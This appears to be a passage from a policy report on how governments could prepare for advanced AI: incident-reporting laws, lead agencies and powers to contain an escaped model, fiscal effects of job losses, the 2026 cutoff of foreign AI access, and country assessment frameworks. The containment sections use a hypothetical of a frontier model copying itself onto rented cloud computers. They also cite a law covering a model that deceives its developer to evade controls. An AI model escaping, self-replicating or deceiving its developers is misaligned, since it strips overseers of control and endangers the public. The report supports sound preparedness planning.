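The percentages deserve little weight. No state has contained an escaped frontier model, so many of the scores are informed guesses. Rating everything would take at least 1,820 judgements (65 capabilities × 28 scenarios), and several times that with enough raters to check one another. Every scenario counts equally, so the choice of scenarios partly determines the result, a bias the method can't remove. The method also describes what a generic competent government would need, but not what Britain or Japan has, what the missing capabilities would cost or when to start building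 them.

### Who would find out about an escaped model?

In the earlier example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers, the developer would probably notice first, or the cloud provider might see a customer behaving strangely. Governments don't routinely monitor either company's systems, so they would depend on someone telling them.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
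| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Five days for a serious security breach, which includes a model copying itself out; two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |

These differences in deadlines matter for software that can copy itself. If the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become two by California's emergency deadline, eight by New York's, 32 by the EU code's and 32,768 by California's ordinary deadline.

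California's definition of an incident is a bigger problem than its deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that escaped but had not yet hurt anyone might not qualify, even though it would be easiest to contain then. The EU code is better here because it explicitly covers the escape itself.

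In California, the most urgent reports go to whichever authority is appropriate, so a developer might have to decide during an emergency whether to call the police, the state or a federal agency. Ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the statute as reproduced by CounselStack, the reporting form must ask for the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. That is enough to raise an alarm, but officials trying to stop a model would also need to know where it was running and what the company had already tried. The Office can pass reports to the governor or federal agencies, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). California also protects whistleblowers employed by frontier developers (McGuireWoods, 2025), which helps if managers decide not to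 report an incident.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a second reporting duty, for serious incidents involving high-risk systems such as medical software. Mengesha and colleagues say it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus postponed many of the duties on high-risk systems, so Article 73 may have little effect until those duties apply.

Even these rules put the EU and the two states ahead of most countries, since the World Internet Conference found fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents in fewer than 30 per cent of the countries it assessed. A report is useful only if the agency that receives it can act on it, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that the laws assume it can.

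### Which agency would take charge?

In Britain, the department with day-to-day responsibility for a subject leads the response when something goes wrong. For an escaped model, that would presumably be the technology ministry, which has the AI Security Institute and the AI risk register. If the model were disrupting hospitals, the health department would also have a claim to lead. The Cabinet Office has written internal plans for each catastrophic risk, including when it would take over from the lead department, according to the UK government's progress report to the COVID-19 inquiry. It isn't clear whether any of these plans covers AI.

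Britain's most useful tool here is the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of whether the government could cope with the worst cases it plans for. In 2026 it covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team looked for weaknesses in it, with help from the Government Office for Science. Witnesses to the inquiry behind the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* had called for a similar "red team" in 2021, but to challenge the risk assessment. The Cabinet Office has also piloted independent panels to examine plans for the largest crises, which partly answers Hilton's complaint that nobody checked whether departments' plans were good.

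Mengesha and colleagues think Britain can currently prepare for a sudden AI crisis only through the assessment, because the register classes AI as a chronic risk. They say the assessment still lacks a set of AI scenarios and that no department is responsible for working out what the government as a whole would need. They found that every scenario in their library could occur in at least two of the futures in *AI Scenarios 2030*, so the Cabinet Office could start with material the government already accepts as plausible.

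China has gone furthest in naming AI as a possible national emergency. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Chinese plans divide emergency management into prevention, warning, response and recovery. The conference version of the same paper, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk*, reports that officials were still working out how to carry out prevention and warning for AI. It suggests borrowing from frontier developers' safety policies, under which developers test for dangerous capabilities before release and decide in advance how they will respond to any they find.

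In September 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee added a guide for companies. It sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks, and grades their severity, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The guide helps companies follow China's generative AI service rules, which exempt models they don't offer to the public. The guide may therefore help little if an unreleased model escapes from a laboratory, though the national plan could still apply.

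The United States began studying AI emergencies before it began planning for them. *AI emergency preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined whether federal agencies could detect and respond to three threats: a model that escapes human control, foreign theft of a model's weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In October 2025 RAND published an outline for planning a response to loss of control. The administration had already told agencies, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, to add AI to their guidance on responding to cyber incidents. That would help with an escaped model that behaved like a computer virus, but it doesn't settle who would lead if the cybersecurity agency, the FBI and the Commerce Department all claimed the role. The president's AI task force could decide this before its deadline in February 2027.

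The EU's AI Office would receive the developer's report, but each member state would run its own emergency response. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers above its compute threshold to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, though the rule covered no model at first. India's guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents. Singapore and Japan have strong general emergency services, but public documents show no AI emergency plan in either country.

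### Powers to contain the model

The lead agency would need to make the cloud provider identify the customer, cut off the computers and keep the records. Many AI laws create powers over developers, which are poorly suited to this task. For example, the European Commission can press a developer to withdraw its model, but in this case the developer has already lost control of the model and the cloud provider is a different company.

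Britain might have to fall back on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations. These could probably bind a company with computers in Britain. But the government has little experience of using the Act in a national crisis. During COVID-19 it passed a new law instead, and it is now reviewing the Act. If the computers were abroad, ministers would have to ask another government for help. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, so most countries' plans should name a contact in the US government.

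Shutting down an AI system could also cause harm, because the same data centre may run a hospital's records or a bank's payments. Officials need to know beforehand which services share the data centre and how those services would manage without it. If a plan covers containment but not recovery, officials could be afraid to order a shutdown.

After an AI emergency, investigators would need logs from the developer and the cloud provider, and other companies would need to know what went wrong. From 2027, California will publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents reported to it. The summary will be useful for spotting trends but far too slow to warn another developer whose model has the same flaw.

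### Does AI need its own emergency plans?

Many emergency planners prefer to prepare for the consequences of a disaster rather than its causes. A hospital without power needs generators whether a storm, a saboteur or an AI system caused the blackout. The British government takes this approach, with good reason. Tim Watson, a cybersecurity professor, told the Lords committee that concentrating on a list of specific disasters can weaken a country's general resilience. If the government wrote a detailed plan for every imaginable AI crisis, it could repeat the mistake it made with influenza.

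General emergency plans work well for recovery because responders can deal with damage, such as a fire, without knowing who caused it. They don't work well for containment because stopping an escaped model requires reaching the computers it runs on, and no general emergency plan lists those.

A short AI supplement to the general plan would probably be enough. It would name the lead agency, list contacts at developers and cloud providers, set out the legal power to cut off computing, and identify the services to protect first. It would cost little because it would need only a few officials and some legal advice. Research cited by the Lords committee found that spending on reducing disaster risk returns about four times its cost on average, though that figure comes from more familiar hazards.

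### Questions to ask of a country

1. Does a published plan name the agency that would lead if an AI model were running outside its developer's control?
2. Must a developer report such an escape within a day or so, even if nobody has been hurt yet?
3. Can that agency lawfully order a cloud provider to cut off a customer within hours, and does it know which essential services would go down too?
4. Has the government checked its emergency capabilities against a varied set of AI scenarios in the past two years?

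## Plans for economic disruption and dependence on foreign AI

A state could test every frontier model, regulate AI well and still be overwhelmed by its economic effects. Demand for labour might fall quickly, cutting household incomes and tax revenue just as more people need support. Another government, or one of a handful of companies, might withdraw AI that hospitals and banks rely on. Most governments have tools for ordinary recessions that would help with job losses, but few seem to have a plan for losing access to AI, even though the United States briefly cut off its allies in June 2026.

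### When wages and tax revenue fall together

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 20 million workers who each earn 40,000 a year, and the government takes 30 per cent of wages in tax. This and its other taxes raise a total of 400 billion a year. AI then replaces 2 million of these workers, who had earned 80 billion a year between them. Their employers pay a foreign AI company 20 billion a year to do the same work and keep the other 60 billion as profit, which the government taxes at 20 per cent. Each unemployed worker receives 15,000 a year.

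| Effect on the budget | Calculation | Billions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lost tax on wages | 30% of 80 billion | −24 |
| Income support | 2 million × 15,000 | −30 |
| Extra tax on profits | 20% of 60 billion | +12 |
| Total | | −42 |

The government is short by more than a tenth of its revenue, although the country produces as much as before. To close the gap by taxing profits alone, it would need another 210 billion in taxable profit. Transformative AI might well produce that much growth, but the growth could come years after the job losses, or in another country.

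Two of the assumptions matter most. If half the workers soon found new jobs at their old pay, the gap would shrink to 15 billion. If the foreign AI company instead raised its price from 20 billion to 60 billion, employers would have less profit to tax and the gap would grow to 50 billion.

### Conflicting evidence on young workers

A government has to notice a fall in demand for labour before it can respond, and the evidence from 2026 shows how hard that is. In the United States, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad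 evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026).

These results may all be right. Employers usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so a change would appear in hiring figures first, and a weak economy can hurt young people in every occupation. But a minister might do nothing after seeing only the Canadian study, or start an expensive programme after seeing only the American one.

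Statisticians need monthly figures on hiring and pay by age and occupation to distinguish the effects of AI from those of an ordinary slowdown. They could then compare jobs exposed to AI with similar jobs that AI can't yet do. Britain publishes timely payroll figures from tax records, but these don't include occupation. Its statistics office also had to suspend estimates from its main labour survey in 2023 because too few people responded. In the United States, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, which gives her successors a reason to fear publishing bad news.

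The American and British governments have at least taken steps to monitor AI's effects on work. America's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the labour department, and Britain announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026.

### Income support, triggers and taxes

Economists have proposed universal basic incomes, taxes on computing power and public shares in AI companies, but governments have mostly adopted older, more modest measures.

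The United States already has an automatic trigger for extending unemployment benefit. Most states pay the benefit for up to 26 weeks. A state must offer up to 13 more weeks when the share of insured workers claiming it reaches 5 per cent and is at least 120 per cent of its average for the same period in the previous two years. But the trigger counts only people who qualify for the benefit, so it would miss graduates who never found a first job, among whom AI's effects may be appearing first.

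COVID-19 showed how fast governments can pay people, and what slows them down. Britain announced its furlough scheme in March 2020 and took the first claims a month later. The scheme supported 11.7 million jobs and cost about £70 billion. The US Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefit, partly because the states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a separate top-up for each person. The EU lent 19 member states about €98 billion for schemes like Britain's, through a fund that closed in 2022.

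Furlough is a poor model for AI, however, because it keeps people attached to jobs that are expected to come back. Singapore's newer scheme is a better fit. Since April 2025 it has paid lower- and middle-income residents who lose their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months while they train or look for work. That would help someone change occupation, but the payments would end too soon to cover a long fall in demand for labour. India guarantees rural households a number of days of paid manual work, which would do little for programmers who lose their jobs in Bengaluru.

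Taxes have changed least. Taxes on labour provide about half of the EU's tax revenue. Singapore is better protected against a fall in labour taxes because returns on its national reserves provide roughly a fifth of government revenue, but it built those reserves over decades. South Korea trimmed a tax break for automation in 2017, which slightly reduced the incentive to replace workers but created no new source of revenue. Countries that don't host AI companies will find it hard to tax their profits. In January 2026 governments agreed to exempt groups based in the United States from much of the 15 per cent global minimum tax.

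None of the eight jurisdictions seems to have tied a benefit or a tax change to a measure of AI's effects. The easiest improvement would be to add youth hiring to the existing triggers.

### Two models switched off in an evening

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control order barring all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for all customers to comply. Export controls thus had much the same effect as a power to block AI models, which American AI law lacks.

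Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release and wanted the models locked down until the government had hardened its own defences. Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence only of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find.

The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A European Commission spokesman said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Neither could reverse the decision. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had been relaxed, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

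Past access was a poor guide to this risk. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by four American companies and found that 11 per cent reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7 per cent for Britain. That record is fairly good, but the data end in May 2026, a month before the cut-off, and a late release does far less damage than suddenly losing a model already in use.

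### Europe's position since 2025

Europe's weakness on computing and funding has hardly changed since Negele and colleagues measured it in 2025.

| Measure | 2025 study | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI computing capacity | About 5 per cent | Still roughly 5 per cent in 2026 |
| Share of AI venture funding | 6 per cent for EU start-ups (first half of 2024) | 6 per cent for the EU and 5 per cent for the UK in 2025 |
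| Gap behind the best models | 6 to 12 months | Possibly shorter since October 2026 |

The computing figures are uncertain. The 2025 estimate came from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers. The newer estimate comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, which has Europe's share reaching 8 per cent in 2028 and then falling back to slightly above 5 per cent by 2031. The OECD's funding figures are more reliable. American companies received $194 billion of AI venture capital in 2025 and EU companies received $15.8 billion.

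Models are the one area of probable progress. According to *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026), the French company Mistral announced an open-weight model in October, Large 4, that put France third in the world for AI capability, behind the United States and China. Mistral describes it as competitive with the strongest open models. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, so Europe's gap may now be closer to four months than to twelve. But this estimate relies on Mistral's assessment of its own product, and its American rivals have released new models since.

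Having computers on national soil doesn't guarantee control of them. Britain hosts around 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign cloud companies operate most of the rest through management software called a control plane. If those companies or their governments restricted access to this software, the servers could become unusable. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

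### Why Europe's bargaining assets are hard to use

Europe has things other countries need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to build their own and failed. The laser system alone has 457,329 parts. The EU also has about 440 million consumers, and American AI companies need foreign customers to recover the rising cost of training.

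In theory, the Netherlands could delay new ASML machines, or refuse to maintain those already in Taiwan, until Washington restored access to an AI model. Negele and colleagues call this an extreme scenario, don't recommend it, and explain why it would be difficult. ASML relies on an American laser division and American staff, and US export rules cover foreign products made with American technology. Europe depends on the United States for defence, cloud services and energy, so Washington could retaliate in many ways. Using the machines as leverage against China would invite a different kind of retaliation and encourage Chinese companies to replace them. Export licences are mainly a national matter, so the Dutch government would bear much of the pressure for a decision that benefited all 27 EU countries.

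Timing is another problem. A company can switch off a model in an evening, but withholding a lithography machine mostly reduces the supply of chips months or years later. Closing the EU market would be quicker, but it would deprive Europeans of the models they were trying to keep.

These assets are therefore more useful before a crisis, when the EU could ask for a notice period, or an exemption for hospitals and power grids, as part of an ordinary trade agreement. It has bargained this way before, for example when it required Switzerland to accept free movement of people in return for partial access to the single market. An American president could still override such a promise on security grounds, but doing so would break an agreement.

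### Four ways to reduce dependence

| | What it is paying for or doing | What it would still need from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A £500 million fund for AI start-ups and a £1.1 billion hardware plan | Frontier models and most advanced chips |
| European Union | AI factories, which give companies access to public supercomputers, and up to five much larger "gigafactories" | Advanced chips |
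| United Arab Emirates | A 5-gigawatt data centre campus and a stake in Stargate, OpenAI's American data centre project | Advanced chips, with US permission |
| Singapore | Safety diplomacy and the adaptation of foreign open-weight models to the region's languages | Nearly all models and chips |

Britain launched its Sovereign AI Unit in April 2026 to invest in start-ups and lend them public computing power. One aim is to reduce reliance on "a small number of foreign tech giants", according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Each start-up can get up to 1 million chip-hours, roughly a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. That is enough to train a good specialised model but not a frontier one. In November the unit backed the chip designer Fractile (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank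 invest in British firm*, 2026).

British technology executives want £20 billion for sovereign AI, 40 times the size of the fund (Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). This is less than a tenth of the almost €300 billion that the largest American cloud companies announced for data centres in 2025. Kanishka Narayan, then minister for AI, argued for a more modest aim, which Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, summarises as having enough leverage to make independent choices without owning every layer of the technology. That aim is sensible, but the government hasn't said which British asset would have restored access to Fable 5 in June. The national supercomputer, which accounts for £750 million of the hardware plan, isn't due until 2030.

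The EU's plans are larger but not yet on an American scale. Its gigafactories would have about 500,000 advanced chips in total by 2027 or 2028, while OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025. The EU also hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, but only about €7 billion of that was new public money when Negele and colleagues wrote.

The United Arab Emirates has chosen to make its dependence on the United States mutual. Under an agreement with Washington, it could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. In return, it invests in American data centres on a comparable scale and aligns its security standards with American ones. This arrangement gives the United States a financial reason not to cut the Emirates off, but it also limits the Emirates' freedom to disagree with Washington. Singapore has spent less and kept a wider range of partners. Its national AI programme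 has adapted open-weight models from both American and Chinese companies, so no single government could cut off its access to all of them.

### Should countries without frontier developers meet the same criteria?

According to Epoch AI, the United States has produced every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. It would therefore make little sense to mark Singapore down for having no frontier laboratory. The US Government Accountability Office (2026), in *A Framework to Assess U.S. Competitiveness*, accepts that a country need not both develop and deploy AI to be competitive, and preparedness depends even less on having a leading domestic AI company. A domestic laboratory brings skills and bargaining power, but also the risk that one of its models escapes.

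Every country should still have to perform the same six functions, but the evidence required of each should differ. The United States and China need to show that they can inspect models in internal use and stop a dangerous training run, because no other government can do it for them. Singapore can test the models its hospitals use, order a local cloud provider to stop offering one, and negotiate for early warnings, though it can't send inspectors to San Francisco. Smaller countries could also share a testing team.

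Having no AI industry is no reason to judge a country's plans for absorbing shocks more leniently. A country that imports its AI is more exposed to being cut off than the country that makes it, and may collect less tax from the profits, so it needs better plans than the United States.

### Is building domestic AI a form of preparation?

The case for domestic AI has been easy to make since June. As Hazell puts it, a country that rents its AI from abroad leaves "the off switch" with someone else. Hosting models at home helps only partly. A consultant points out in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* that a country can run its own data centres and still depend on foreign companies for the most capable models. A government with its own developers would also find it easier to recruit testers.

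The objection about waste is strong when a country aims to match the frontier. Negele and colleagues cite projections that a single training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. A country that spends a few billion and ends up a year behind will have paid heavily for a model that few people choose to use. The Oxford researchers suggest that Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea share the cost, as European countries did with Airbus. Sharing the cost is more realistic, but the partners would have to agree on who could use the model and who could switch it off.

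Critics also worry that more national projects would speed up the AI race. This concern is persuasive for new frontier developers, who would be under pressure to catch up and might treat safety tests as a delay. It is weaker for computing capacity, because Europe 2031 points out that chip factories are already working close to full capacity, so installing more chips in Europe would mostly leave fewer for other places.

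A fallback for losing access to foreign AI would cost much less than a frontier model. Suppose a million public employees each needed 100,000 tokens from Mistral Large 4, which has 49 billion active parameters, over an eight-hour day. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second might manage a tenth of that in practice, so the service would need around 3,400 chips. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,400. Teams of agents would need far more, and researchers couldn't use Isambard-AI while it ran the service, but keeping basic services going is clearly affordable. Nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded model, though it would gradually fall behind newer ones.

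Governments should first pay for a fallback in case they lose access to foreign AI, including computers that their own staff can operate and a yearly rehearsal in which essential services run on it. After that, they can justify investing in chips or specialised models on ordinary economic grounds. A national attempt to build frontier AI is the hardest to justify as preparation because it costs the most and any result would probably come too late.

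### Questions to ask of a country

1. Does the government publish monthly hiring figures by age and occupation, so that anyone can compare jobs exposed to AI with the rest?
2. Does income support expand automatically when a labour measure reaches a set level, and does that measure include people who have never had a job?
3. Has the government listed the essential services that rely on a foreign AI model, and tested them without it in the past year?
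4. Could the country's own staff run a substitute model on computers that no foreign company or government can switch off?

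## Assessments that score countries on advanced AI

Three assessments published between December 2025 and November 2026 come closer to measuring preparedness than the adoption indexes. One concludes that Europe is unprepared for AGI. Another covers 24 countries and finds that most have standards and agencies for AI but few can control how companies deploy it. The third proposes a scoring method but does not yet apply it to any country's complete set of policies.

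| Assessment | What it covers | Evidence | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negele and colleagues | Europe | About 300 documents in English | A written verdict on three dimensions |
| World Internet Conference | 24 countries | 130 yes-or-no facts about each country | One of five tiers on each of 22 indicators |
| Prabhakar and colleagues | A country's official AI policies on a stated date | The text of laws, budgets and guidance | Scores from 1 to 5 and a weighted total |

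### Three ways for Europe to fail

Negele and colleagues published their study of Europe on 18 December 2025. RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations paid for it from their own income and philanthropic grants. The researchers split preparedness into three dimensions, each guarding against a different failure.

| Dimension | What a government needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
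| Strategic awareness | People who can follow frontier AI and judge what it means | It misses the moment when AI reaches a critical capability, or spends money on the wrong things |
| Competitive position and leverage | Models, chips, money and talent, or control of something other countries need | It understands the situation but can't carry out its plans, and others write the rules |
| Robustness of strategies | Clear goals, enough money, coordination and the ability to change course | Its efforts fragment and it avoids difficult trade-offs |

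The second dimension rates Europe's assets partly on whether a government could use each one during a geopolitical crisis and how other countries might retaliate. ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines therefore earns Europe less credit than one might expect.

On the third dimension, they found that the EU's plans were becoming more ambitious but that responsibility for them was spread across several Commission departments and the member states. In November 2025, two separate projects were called the Frontier AI Initiative, one from the Commission and one from a Franco-German summit, and no details of either had been published. The Commission planned to start its version in early 2026, but the large computing centres it would use were not due until 2027 or 2028.

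EU voting rules could cause further delay, because tax decisions and some spending decisions require every member state to agree. Hungary once used its veto to hold up an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine, and the researchers fear that a single government could also block money for computing or tax breaks for AI specialists.

The study's overall verdict is that Europe is "not adequately prepared for AGI", with serious weaknesses on all three dimensions. The verdict on dependence is convincing, and the American order that cut off Fable 5 in June 2026 strengthens it. The verdicts on the other two dimensions are harder to check because the study sets no threshold for how many specialists the EU AI Office needed or how well coordinated the EU's plans had to be.

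The study has other limits. It gives no result for any single government, because "Europe" sometimes means the EU and sometimes includes Britain, whose AI Security Institute is the study's example for the others to follow. The review covered only documents in English and may have missed important French or German ones. It ended in November 2025, nine months before the Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

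Negele and colleagues mainly assess what the strategies contain, though they acknowledge that carrying out a strategy may matter as much as writing one. Implementation can fall far short of what is written. A year after Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness made 383 recommendations, the EU had fully implemented 43 of them.

Other countries could use the same three dimensions, but the second would need adjusting. If countries were scored on their share of the world's chips and frontier models, nearly all except the United States and China would fail, including some that could test a model and restrict its use at home.

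The study also does not test Europe's existing plans against different futures. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* uses five scenarios, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a take-off in which AI automates its own improvement, and identifies twenty policies that perform well in all of them. This helps a government choose what to do next, but it doesn't grade what the EU has already done.

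### Who assessed the 24 countries

The World Internet Conference (2026) describes itself as an international organisation, founded in July 2022 and based in Beijing. Its November 2026 report on frontier AI has three co-leads, two from Beijing institutions and one, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from the University of Cambridge. The contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, but also the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a French non-profit. People from Chinese institutions and the conference itself wrote the text.

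One of the co-leads, Zeng Yi, co-chairs the conference's AI committee, according to China Daily (2025). He also led work on the AGILE index, which ranks China first in the world. The new report, however, gives no country a total score and includes a warning against treating the results as a ranking. By contrast, an index from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance put China second in July.

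Leaving out a ranking removes one reason to tilt the results, but the choice of indicators can still favour some countries. For example, a country needs legal provisions on AI-generated content to reach the top tier for AI laws. China and the EU have these provisions, but they would not help contain an escaped model. The researchers had to record a document, date and web address for every judgement, which is the best protection against bias if outsiders can inspect those records.

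The sample includes all of the eight jurisdictions compared here except the EU. France, Germany and Italy each get credit for EU law, so one EU regulation can raise all three countries' scores. Laws and institutions count if they existed on 31 August 2026. Actions such as investigations and emergency exercises count if they took place between January 2024 and that date.

### From yes-or-no facts to tiers

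Each of the 22 indicators has a set of yes-or-no facts beneath it, 130 in all. The researchers don't add them up. Each indicator has five tiers, from S at the top to D at the bottom, and every tier above D requires a particular combination of facts. A country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets. These are the conditions for incident reporting:

| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
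| S | An official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, a way to share reports and a published record of handling a specific incident, plus either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident in a public database |
| A | A channel, a legal duty and a published record of handling a specific incident |
| B | A channel, a legal duty or a way to share reports; or both a record of handling an incident and an official response to one in a public database |
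| C | Either that record or that response |
| D | None of these |

This is better than counting policies, because a government can't make up for the lack of a legal duty by publishing more guidance. It also rewards governments for acting. But tier B covers a wide range. A country with only an online form for reporting AI incidents gets a B, and so does one that has a reporting channel, a strict legal duty and a system for sharing reports but whose officials have not yet published anything about a specific incident.

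The World Internet Conference treats tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". It found them in these proportions of the 24 countries:

| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating AI standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Emergency response and recovery | About 40 per cent |
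| Red-teaming and testing of whole systems | Fewer than 40 per cent |
| Sharing risk information across borders and joint exercises | Fewer than 30 per cent |
| Incident reporting | About one-quarter |
| Deployment controls | About one-fifth |

About 16 countries have an established process for writing AI standards, but only about five have established controls on deployment. Deployment is the worst place for a gap, because standards don't stop anyone from deploying a dangerous model.

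The tier rules, however, explain some of this gap. A country can reach tier A for standards by adopting an international standard word for word and joining the international committee that writes them, as long as it has published something since 2024. For deployment controls, tier A requires a legal arrangement for suspending or withdrawing AI systems and a recent case in which an authority suspended, withdrew or restricted one. The deployment test is much harder to meet. It could also reward the wrong thing, because a country whose data protection authority blocked a chatbot over privacy would seem to qualify, even if nobody there could stop a model that helps people make weapons.

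The results are more useful for comparing countries on one indicator than for comparing indicators with each other. Even so, the pattern is consistent across the five indicators that the report links to catastrophic risks: safety research, red-teaming, deployment controls, independent verification and cross-border exercises. On each one, fewer than half the countries reach tier A.

The topics the assessment omits matter as much for transformative AI as those it covers. It excludes military AI, so a government with careful rules for chatbots and none for autonomous weapons would lose no points. None of the 130 facts concerns income support or tax revenue. None specifically addresses models in internal use, so a law that exempts these models earns the same credit as one that covers them.

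### A rubric for reading official policies

Prabhakar and colleagues published their scoring method in August 2026. It has 25 criteria in five categories:

- AI risk governance and safety
- Effectiveness and feasibility, such as whether an agency has the authority and staff to enforce a rule
- Comprehensiveness and scope
- User rights, protection and agency
- Socioeconomic impact and innovation

Each criterion has several sub-criteria, and an evaluator scores each sub-criterion from 1 to 5 and cites the text that justifies the score. A 1 means a proper search found nothing, a 2 means the policies mention the issue but commit nobody to anything, and a 3 means there is a concrete provision with important gaps. A 4 requires clear provisions that cover most of what matters, and a 5 requires full detail on who does what and how. For example, one sub-criterion covers emergency protocols for when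 containment of an AI system fails. A country with clear protocols would get a 4, and one that also had backup ways to contain the system would get a 5.

The researchers publish scores only as an illustration. On the sub-criterion for legal status and force, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act each get a 5 because they are binding statutes, and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework gets a 2 because it is voluntary official guidance.

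As the illustration shows, each score is narrow. The EU can fine a large developer far more than South Korea can, but both laws get full marks here because sanctions are scored in a different part of the rubric. Singapore's guidance may describe good practice more clearly than either statute, but that clarity also earns credit elsewhere.

Because the rubric relies on documents, it can underrate institutions that work well informally. Britain's early access to Claude Mythos, for example, depended on skilled staff and good relationships, and an evaluator would find little evidence of either in official texts. The rubric can also overrate a well-drafted law that nobody enforces. The researchers say that a high score doesn't show that a policy works.

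No one has yet applied the rubric to a complete national portfolio. Doing so would be slow because an evaluator has to find every relevant law and guideline, check which versions are in force, and read them in the original language or a reliable translation. Until someone does this, nobody will know whether the rubric's descriptions of scores 3 and 4 are clear enough to use.

### Unpublished evidence and state laws

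The two methods treat missing evidence differently. For the World Internet Conference, "No" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, but the country still loses credit. Prabhakar and colleagues give a score of 1 when a thorough search finds nothing. When a search is inconclusive, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. They also report what share of the rubric they could score.

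Suppose a criterion has three sub-criteria. A country scores 4 on two of them, and the third concerns a testing procedure that the government hasn't published. Under the "not scorable" rule, the criterion averages 4.0. If the government has no such procedure, the third score should be 1 and the average 3.0, so the published score is a point too high. Under the conference's rule, a capable government that keeps its procedure secret looks weaker than it is.

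The United States has an unpublished framework for testing frontier models, so one method would give the country no credit for the framework's contents and the other would leave them out of the calculation. A fairer approach is to report a range. In the example, the missing score could be anything from 1 to 5, so the criterion lies between 3.0 and 4.3. A wide range shows readers that they know little about the country, which neither single figure does.

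State laws create a similar problem. The conference's researchers are allowed to count them if they note where each law applies. Prabhakar and colleagues leave them out unless an evaluator decides otherwise in advance. California's SB 53 is the clearest American rule on models in internal use, so the United States could look much better prepared under the first method than under the second. Counting SB 53 seems right for a framework on frontier AI, because most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California. The same reasoning wouldn't justify national credit for a state law that covers few of the leading developers.

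### Would two evaluators give the same scores?

A scoring method is of little use if the result depends on who applies it. Prabhakar and colleagues want at least two people to score each country separately and to measure their agreement before they discuss any differences. For two evaluators they recommend weighted Cohen's kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average disagreement ÷ average disagreement expected by chance)

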